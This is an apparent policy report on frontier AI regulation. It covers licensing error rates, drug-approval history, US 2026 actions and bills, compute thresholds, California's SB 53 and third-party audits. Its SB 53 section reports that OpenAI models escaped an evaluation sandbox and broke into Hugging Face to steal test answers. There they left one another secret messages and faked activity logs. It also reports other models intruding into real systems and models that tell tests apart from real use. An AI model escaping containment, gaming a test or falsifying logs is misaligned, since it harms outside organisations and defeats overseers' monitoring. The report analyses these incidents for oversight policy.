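The appeal frees nine in ten of the safe models but nearly doubles the number of dangerous releases. A better test frees as many safe models without increasing the number of dangerous releases, so spending money on better tests can do more good than spending it on extra procedure. The rows with two tests also depend on the assumption that the tests' errors are independent. If both tests use the same questions, the second will mostly repeat the first one's errors, and the appeal will achieve little.

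The result also depends heavily on how many of the models are dangerous. If 20 out of 100 were dangerous, the original test would stop 16 of them along with eight safe models, so two thirds of the refusals would be correct. A test that works well on a risky group may produce mostly false alarms when an authority applies it to every model. This supports requiring licences only for the highest-risk models, as *Frontier AI Regulation* recommends.

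In practice nobody would know these error rates. The authority may learn that it licensed a dangerous model if the model causes a widely reported accident, but it will rarely learn that it refused a safe one, because that model is never used. Officials who hear about only the first kind of error will tend to become too strict.

### What drug approval shows

The United States has required companies to show that new drugs are safe since 1938. Under the original law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Congress tightened the law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, mostly in Europe. Companies then had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could not sell it until the FDA approved it.

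The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of how the 1962 drug law affected the number of new drugs in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a model that predicted the number of new drugs each year, mainly from the size of the prescription market two years before. The model predicted that companies would keep introducing about 40 new drugs a year after 1962, but they introduced about 16.

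Peltzman then estimated how much patients would have gained from the missing drugs, and subtracted the money they saved by not buying useless ones. He found little sign that the earlier drugs had been worse, judging partly by whether doctors kept prescribing them. He concluded that, on balance, the 1962 amendments hurt consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

Later work suggests that Peltzman blamed the amendments for too much. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require companies to prove that drugs worked. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The American rules may therefore have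 doubled the cost of a new drug, but something else was making drugs harder to find in both countries.

Defenders of the FDA also objected to counting every new drug equally, since the missing ones might have been minor variations on existing medicines. The older drugs were also not all as good as Peltzman thought. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products approved between 1938 and 1962, it eventually judged more than 1,000 ineffective. Many of these were combinations or new versions of older medicines, so the review doesn't directly refute his figures for new chemicals. But it suggests that doctors had gone on prescribing many drugs that did not work.

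Peltzman's estimate would be a poor guide to the cost of an AI licence even if it were exactly right, because he measured the effect of adding a requirement to prove effectiveness to a system that already checked safety. Under that earlier system, set up by a 1938 law, thalidomide never went on general sale in the United States because an FDA reviewer kept asking for more evidence. An AI authority would probably check only for danger and leave customers to judge whether a model works well.

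Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to fund FDA reviewers, and the agency has worked to deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems afterwards. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, a legislature that gives an AI authority a 30-day limit but too few staff may get worse decisions just before the deadline.

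### Why a model is harder to license than a medicine

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make drug approval workable, and AI meets only some of them. One condition is that the regulator can identify the product. A drug molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer can retrain an AI model, give it new tools or change its instructions. Requiring a new licence for every change would produce more applications than the authority could read, while requiring none would let a company get approval for one system and sell a different one.

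Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for instance, so regulators have standard ways to measure liver damage and calculate how often it happens. AI testers have neither a settled list of dangers nor past catastrophes to count. In 2024, Smith described AI evaluation as "very much in its infancy". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models, unlike drugs, increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good test result may show only how the model behaves in tests.

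Drug regulators can also usually see what companies are doing, because a new medicine passes through hospitals, doctors and insurers before many people take it. An AI company can use a new model internally without telling anyone. An AI model can also harm people who never used it, as it would if a criminal used one to shut down a hospital's computers, whereas the patient who weighs a drug's risks against its benefits is the one who takes it.

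In some ways, AI is easier to license than drugs. Testers can run the same model thousands of times in a week without endangering a patient. Only a few companies make frontier models, so the authority knows whom to watch. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may depend on an industry with few firms, though they have no proof.

### The United States in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026 (June 1 according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

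On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. That summer OpenAI also began releasing GPT-5.6 with a limited preview, at the government's request. In October an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system.

The framework followed in August, but the administration did not publish it. In early November The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. The same month the Associated Press reported on the independence of the government staff who test the models.

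These events show that the US government could control the release of a frontier model without a licensing law, and that the companies complied, at least for a few weeks. But nobody has shown that the 19 days prevented an attack, or measured what customers lost while the models were unavailable. To estimate either, an analyst would have to know what the government was worried about and whether Anthropic changed anything before July 1.

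The events also provide little evidence about how a formal licence would perform. A company that applies under a published standard can find out what to test, and outsiders can later compare the decision with the standard. When the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether a refusal was based on a real danger or a political quarrel. Secret approval also raises legal and moral objections that don't depend on its results.

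### The MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act

In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft bill that would have legally required developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The bill would have let the commerce secretary demand proof of those steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). It would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

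Two stronger proposals followed in the first week of December. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which has sponsors from both parties. Both would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. (So would the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill that relies on outside verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards.)

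MONITOR is a full licensing bill because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say this would make the Trump administration's current practice official.

Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors also promised civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

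The two bills differ most when officials do nothing. Under MONITOR, a model stays off the market if the regulator never answers the application. Under SAFE, a model that meets the standards can apparently go ahead unless the commerce secretary steps in. Congress abandoned a default like SAFE's for drugs in 1962, when it replaced a system in which the FDA's silence meant approval. An understaffed regulator would therefore harm developers more under MONITOR and the public more under SAFE.

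Even so, Hashim and colleagues judge SAFE to be the stronger bill, and by their description it reaches further. It would cover models that a company uses only internally, which a release licence would not. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of the work. The centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

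SAFE's main weakness is timing. The power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of the developers' duties would start in July 2028. Until then, the commerce secretary could stop a dangerous model but would not have the compulsory test results that might show it was dangerous.

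Neither bill is law yet, so any claim about how many dangerous models either would stop is a prediction.

### Who could influence the licensing authority

An authority that can hold back a product worth billions will face pressure from the companies that make it. The usual worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. *Frontier AI Regulation* warns that this is more likely when officials know much less than the companies do, because they have to rely on the companies to explain the technology. Its proposed remedies include hiring independent experts, moving staff between roles, and making officials wait before joining a company they regulated.

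These remedies would matter a lot under SAFE. An evaluator who works inside a company every day sees things a visitor would miss, but may also come to share the company's concern about deadlines and its view of acceptable risk. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would make this less likely, though they would have to learn new systems after each move.

Outside testers have a reason to favour a developer that chooses and pays them. As Bot Mutiny describes it, Anthropic's draft would allow companies to pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That would rule out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to write one.

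None of this protects the licensing authority from political pressure. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary. A secretary with the power to block releases could use it against a company that had criticised the president, or approve a friend's model too quickly. Congress could make that harder by giving the decision to officials with fixed terms, requiring them to publish their reasons and allowing a court to review them quickly. Each of these steps would slow decisions. Some reasons would have to stay secret because they describe how to misuse a model, but a court could examine those in private.

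### Small companies and foreign rivals

Critics predict that licensing would protect the largest AI companies from competition. Smith, who favours considering licences, agrees that excessive rules could keep a few firms dominant. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over many products, and it can survive a three-month delay that might bankrupt a new company.

Supporters of licensing reply that a licence for frontier models wouldn't apply to most new companies, and that those training such models would find it harder to raise the enormous sums needed for computing power than to apply for a licence. *Frontier AI Regulation* also suggests subsidies for smaller developers. The reply is persuasive as long as the legal threshold keeps up with the frontier. If a law fixes the threshold at 10^26 operations and computing gets cheaper, more companies, including smaller ones, will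 need a licence each year, and the share of dangerous models among the applications may fall. As in the invented example, the authority would then hold back more safe models for each dangerous one it stopped.

Another objection is that American developers would wait for permission while foreign rivals moved ahead. Mark and Scher answer that requiring approval would make the United States more competitive, because it would stop companies from handing valuable technology to rivals. That is a good answer where a company wants to publish its weights, or where a licence forces it to improve its security against theft. It doesn't address the time a company loses waiting to sell a model that no rival could have stolen.

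The effect of a licensing delay depends on what the licence covers. A developer waiting for a release licence can keep training its next model, so a 30-day review delays its sales by 30 days but need not slow its research. A development licence can stop the research too. If a developer is six months ahead of its nearest foreign rival, a 30-day wait before each of three successive training runs could cut its lead in half.

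American law could also require foreign developers to get a licence before selling a model in the United States, which would remove part of their advantage there. It could do little about a foreign model whose weights are already free to download, and an American company that was refused a licence could fairly point out that its customers were using such a model.

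## Compute reporting: what thresholds reveal and miss

A government can ask who is training the largest AI models without holding back their release. Under compute reporting rules, whether a developer must report usually depends on how much computing power it uses, so the method of calculating that amount matters a good deal.

### Working out the number

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. Developers train it on text that they have cut into tokens, which are mostly words or pieces of words. To predict one token, the model does about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

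**Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the European Union's threshold of 10^25, but well under half of the 10^26 that California and New York use. A model trained on the same amount of text would need about 1.07 trillion parameters to reach 10^26.

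The compute estimate counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token, and many recent models use a small fraction of theirs. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token would take only 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train on Llama's text. It would fall below both thresholds despite having more than twice as many parameters as Llama.

Outsiders can also estimate compute from the hardware. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip can in theory do 10^15 operations a second. If the chips achieve 40% of that, the run uses about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. An outsider who knows only that the true share is between 30% and 50% would estimate 2.6 to 4.3 × 10^25. That range is enough to place this model between the European and American thresholds, but it would be little help in classifying a model close to either one.

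### From a report to a decision

A compute report doesn't prevent harm by itself, but it gives an agency time to act. Suppose a developer tells an agency in March that it will start a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in April and finish in August. The agency has five months to ask how the company will protect the model from theft and to book testers. It could also warn hospitals and water companies that a better hacking tool may exist by autumn. If the agency first heard of the model on release day, it would be too late for most of this.

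But someone at the agency has to read the notice and know enough to ask the right questions. The compute figure shows that the model is large but not whether it is dangerous, so officials would need test results before making any serious decision. If the August tests go badly, someone must also have the power to delay the release.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that "information is only as valuable as the actions it informs." They argue that if reports stay inside a state agency with little authority, society bears the burden of the reporting and gets few of the benefits. The federal government would usually have to deal with a threat to national security, so they find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of what companies report about their internal use of AI.

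California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives companies' reports but cannot order a company to shut a model down. Under recommendations the state released in November 2026, the state would set baseline safety standards, require reports of more kinds of incident, and gain the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

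Reports can also help legislators decide what to regulate later. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes this as the main purpose of California's law. A government may lock in rules that don't work if it acts too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits. Making companies disclose evidence now should make the next law better, even if no official ever stops a model, but this depends on companies disclosing what legislators need to know.

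### What each law asks for

A compute report is easily confused with a safety framework, or with an incident report, which a company files after something goes wrong. California and New York use compute to decide which developers have duties, but neither state requires developers to report their compute.

The United States briefly had a compute reporting requirement. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. They also had to describe their security measures and share safety test results. Owners of computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second had to report those too. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

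The department's proposed rule of September 2024 would have required companies to report each quarter on the training runs they planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had made the rule final. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the order showed this kind of reporting to be workable. That seems generous, since regular quarterly reporting never began. Ansari also notes that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company tried to mislead.

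The EU's AI Act has the clearest compute reporting duty now in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but if it fails, it must assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents.

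These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports the analyst Anton Leicht's view that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. The Commission has had the power to fine for only a few months, which is too short a time to show whether he is right.

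California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a short transparency report for each new frontier model and to tell Cal OES about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack.

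Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law sets no particular safety standards for these frameworks, as a California State Assembly analysis notes, so each company largely writes its own rules. The same companies must send Cal OES, usually every three months, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Under that wording, a company could report less by assessing less. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment with no minimum content, companies have a reason to do the assessment badly or skip it.

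New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It has the same compute threshold and definition of a critical safety incident, but gives developers 72 hours to report one. Illinois passed a third, similar law in 2026 that also requires audits, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

| Rule | Compute report | Incident report | Maximum penalty |
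|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Runs above 10^26 operations and very large clusters, to the Commerce Department | None | $10,000 and a year in prison, under the Defense Production Act |
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 FLOP, to the European Commission, within two weeks | To the EU's AI Office, without undue delay | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
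| California SB 53 | None | To Cal OES within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | None | To the state within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California and the EU set very different maximum penalties. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) gives California's as $1 million per violation, which the state's attorney general has to seek. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. A Californian fine might still hurt the company's reputation, but the company would not delay a valuable release just to avoid the payment.

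### The first year of California's law

Nobody outside the state government can yet judge SB 53 by counting reports. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and Cal OES will write a yearly summary without company names, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The first summary is not due until 2027. So far, most of the public evidence comes from disputes over particular cases.

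The first dispute arose in February 2026, when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards to prevent models with a high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said the model had reached the high-risk level and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without those safeguards. OpenAI disputed this reading of its framework.

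Whoever was right, the law had given outsiders a public document to hold the company to. But it took an outside group to notice the possible violation. Three months earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted that enforcement would depend on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to check compliance.

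The more serious test came that summer, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off, when the models found an unknown flaw in the test system and got onto the internet. They apparently broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

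In August a Cal OES official told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require actual injury, death or enormous damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk".

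The law excludes tests designed to bring out deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exclusion is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the incident met any of the conditions, partly because the public did not know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

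After the official spoke, a report by the research group METR found that the models had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. This makes the case for deception much stronger. It is still hard to say whether a break-in that did limited damage shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but a company shouldn't have to settle that before it reports the incident. As Arnold and Llerena point out, officials need such reports to find out how dangerous an incident was.

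The hack led Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test logs. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the same hearing that Anthropic found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). One case involved a model that Anthropic does not count as frontier. SB 53 encourages reports about such models but doesn't require them, and Guru suggested that legislators consider whether the compute threshold is too high.

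Mission Local also mentions a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to a May incident in which AI agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed it. This is a strong argument for a wider reporting duty, because it shows that voluntary disclosure misses incidents even at a company that publicised its most embarrassing case. The EU's wider rules may not have solved this problem. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report another incident that month involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and legal uncertainty about the duty may be part of the reason.

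A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover all of AI companies' cybersecurity incidents. That limit is reasonable, because an office receiving thousands of trivial reports might miss a serious one. But SB 53 leaves out near misses and has no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report, according to research that Schwab and colleagues cite. Requiring a short notice whenever a model enters another organisation's systems without permission would cover the Hugging Face hack but not every stolen password.

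Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. OpenAI, which had opposed California's earlier, stricter bill, has since asked the state to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

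Supporters still think the law was a sensible place to begin. John Bailey (2026), in *Regulating the Frontier*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step but say California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The first year supports both points. Critics now have published frameworks to check, but the duty to report incidents did not cover the case that did most to change legislators' minds.

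### Why training compute is a rough guide to danger

A compute threshold can cover too many models. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. In a forecast published that year, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning expected between 103 and 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. These figures are outsiders' estimates, because many developers no longer publish their training compute.

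The number of models above a fixed threshold rises as developers buy more computing power. Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, according to figures Ansari cites. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a model that was at the frontier when a legislature set the threshold would soon be ordinary. Regulators with few technical staff might then spend their time on models that are no longer a concern.

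Ansari also cites a recommendation that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. That would reduce the number of reports and change which developers send them. Schwab and colleagues, using outside estimates of compute, put France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below 10^26 as of July 2026. The higher threshold could therefore have exempted Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, from the EU's extra duties.

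The same threshold can miss capable models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Suppose a model of Llama's size generates 5 trillion tokens of text, which are then used to train a model with 30 billion parameters. Generating the text takes about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token, and training the small model takes 0.9 × 10^24. The total is about half of the EU's threshold, even though the small model may have acquired much of the large one's knowledge.

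Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though they think its training compute almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations. Models of this type also do better on many tasks when they have more time to think, so a customer who pays for ten times as much thinking gets a more capable system with the same training compute.

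How to count training compute is also becoming less clear. Developers used to spend about 99% of it on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025 observers thought that later training, which teaches the model to reason and behave as its developer wants, took 10% to 20%. If a company spends 9 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining, the model stays just under the American threshold when later training is 5% of the total, but crosses it at 20%, which brings the total to about 1.1 × 10^26.

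California's law counts later training, but Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases. A training run may crash and restart from an earlier point, so the company repeats some of the work. A model may go on learning after its release. Or a large model may discover a more efficient design for a small one, whose abilities would then come from compute that nobody counted. Regulators could decide how to count each case, but states might decide differently, and companies would have a reason to prefer whichever method kept them below the threshold.

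### Figures that nobody checks

The thresholds also depend on companies reporting truthfully. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to verify a developer's compute figures or detect unreported training runs.

No public record of training compute exists, so people can't settle simple questions of fact. Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that no company had met "the thresholds" in SB 53 when the bill passed in September 2025. Mission Local took her to mean the threshold for reporting incidents. If she meant the compute threshold, her statement conflicts with outside estimates that the largest training runs had probably crossed 10^26 that year.

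Cloud companies could provide some of the missing evidence. They already record how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, to calculate bills. An authority could compare these records with a developer's report. However, the records would not cover chips the developer owns, and one company's records would not show the total for a developer who uses several cloud companies.

Electricity use is another clue. If each of the 10,000 chips in the earlier example draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the run uses 336,000 kilowatt-hours a day. That is more than 90 times the figure Ansari reports for BLOOM, an older language model. A site that size is hard to hide, but its electricity use does not show whether the chips are training an AI model or simulating the climate.

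The most direct solution would be a tamper-resistant counter inside each chip that records the chip's operations. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop one and another four years to get it into enough data centres. Even if development had started in early 2026, regulators could not rely on these counters before late 2031. Until then, ordinary inspections and penalties for false statements are more realistic.

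### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these problems by regulating companies. The law would cover any firm that spent more than a set annual amount on AI research or computing power. They point out that the United States already regulates banks and insurers at the company level, partly because their products change too quickly for a rule about each one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are developing frontier systems.

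Suppose a company trains ten models a year with 5 × 10^25 FLOP each. No single model reaches the American threshold, but together they use five times the threshold amount. A rule based on the company's total spending would cover the company and all its models, including any small model it distils from a large one. The authority could also ask about dangers not tied to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or leaking a secret training method.

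Anthropic's three test incidents support this approach, because a company-based rule could have required a report about all of them, whether or not each model counted as frontier. Spending may also be easier to check than FLOP, because large companies must already keep audited accounts.

A spending rule, like a compute threshold, can miss a small company that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model. A large company might split its research among several smaller firms, so the law would have to add their spending together. A big firm's harmless translation tool would come under the same authority as its most powerful model, although the law could require much less information about it.

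California's SB 53 mixes the two approaches by applying its fullest duties only to developers that pass both the compute and the revenue tests. Requiring both keeps small companies out, but a model below the compute threshold can fall outside those duties however rich its developer is. A proposed ballot measure went further towards regulating companies. It would have created a state commission with authority over firms that do substantial AI research in California and meet certain tests of scale, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).

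### Compute as a first filter

Compute is still useful as a trigger. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Officials and companies don't have to agree first on which abilities are dangerous, and almost every business that uses AI can see immediately that the rule doesn't apply to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that nobody has found a property of models that works better.

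The threshold matters less if crossing it leads only to a short report. Even at the highest estimate from the dispute over hours, about $815,500 per company, a lower threshold that covered 50 more developers would cost them about $41 million a year in total. Using the same low threshold for licensing could be far more expensive, because the authority would hold back safe models as well. A sensible law could therefore set a low threshold for reports and use test results, company size or both to decide who faces heavier duties.

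Officials also need a way to deal with models that a compute threshold misses. The European Commission can apply the extra duties to a model below 10^25 FLOP if it judges the model's abilities or reach to be comparable to those of models above that threshold. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend a new definition, but the old one applies until the legislature changes the law.

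## Third-party audits: who checks, with what access and to what effect

Developers write their own compute reports and safety frameworks, and outsiders usually have to take them on trust. An audit law would require someone outside the company to check them. How much harm that prevents depends on the audit's design.

### From the scope to the consequences

An auditor could test a single model or examine how the whole company handles safety. Brundage and colleagues favour auditing the whole company, because a developer can also cause harm through a model it uses only internally or fails to protect from theft. Their audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. A narrower audit costs less but may miss the source of a problem. The Hugging Face break-in began during one of OpenAI's internal tests,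 which an audit of released products would not have covered.

The auditor also needs a standard to compare the company with. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that became California's frontier AI law, describes an amendment under which auditors would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols. Companies would have had a reason to promise less, because a company that promised very little could have passed such an audit more easily than one that promised a lot. An outside standard removes that incentive but requires someone other than the company to write it.

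Access determines what the auditor can find. Most outside assessments of AI use only public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers that allow deeper access usually arrange it through private contracts, and can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

Suppose a manager tells an engineer to sign the release form when she has finished only half of her tests. An auditor who had only the company's public report would read that the tests were complete. An auditor with the test logs would see that they were not, and one who could interview the engineer in private might find out why. Developers have fair reasons to protect their secrets, so Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

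In many industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them.

If an auditor reports only a pass, readers learn little about how closely the auditor looked. The opinion may also go out of date within days if the company changes the model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each opinion, and want the opinion to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. A new release or a serious incident would lead to a fresh review.

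The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public would get a version without the sensitive details. If only the board sees a bad report, the company can ignore it without risking embarrassment. Even a regulator who sees it can do little without the power to fine the company or stop the model's release.

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose frontier developers have 100 serious safety faults in total. The audits cover 80 of them, and auditors find half of those. Auditors report 70% of the faults they find, and companies fix 60% of those reported. The audits then lead companies to fix about 17 of the 100 faults.

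| Audit design | Faults fixed out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original design | 17 |
| Audits cover only released products, which have 40 of the faults | 8 |
| Better access, so auditors find 80% of the faults in scope | 27 |
| More independent auditors, who report 95% of what they find | 23 |
| Better access and more independent auditors | 36 |
| No penalty for a bad report, so companies fix only 10% of reported faults | 3 |

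In the earlier break-even example, the $5 billion rule had to remove a quarter of the risk to pay for itself. If every fault carries the same risk, the original audit removes less than that, and the audit with better access removes just enough, as long as the better access adds little to the cost.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Within this chain, the best evidence is on the share of problems that auditors report honestly, though it comes from audits of factories. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

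In 1996, Gujarat began requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and send a report to the regulator. The regulator could ban an auditor who filed false reports and could close a plant that filed none. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

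The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half (233) at random for a reformed system, and the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. Under the reform, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

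The researchers also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, to see how honest its auditors were. For soot and other particles in the air, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

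The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the reformed plants, so the improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives and not just from finding more honest auditors.

The plants with reformed audits also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, a modest difference compared with the usual variation in the readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants.

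The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Other evidence in the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped. But the reform did not end false reporting or lead more plants to submit audits. In each of the two years, about three in ten plants in the reformed group failed to submit one.

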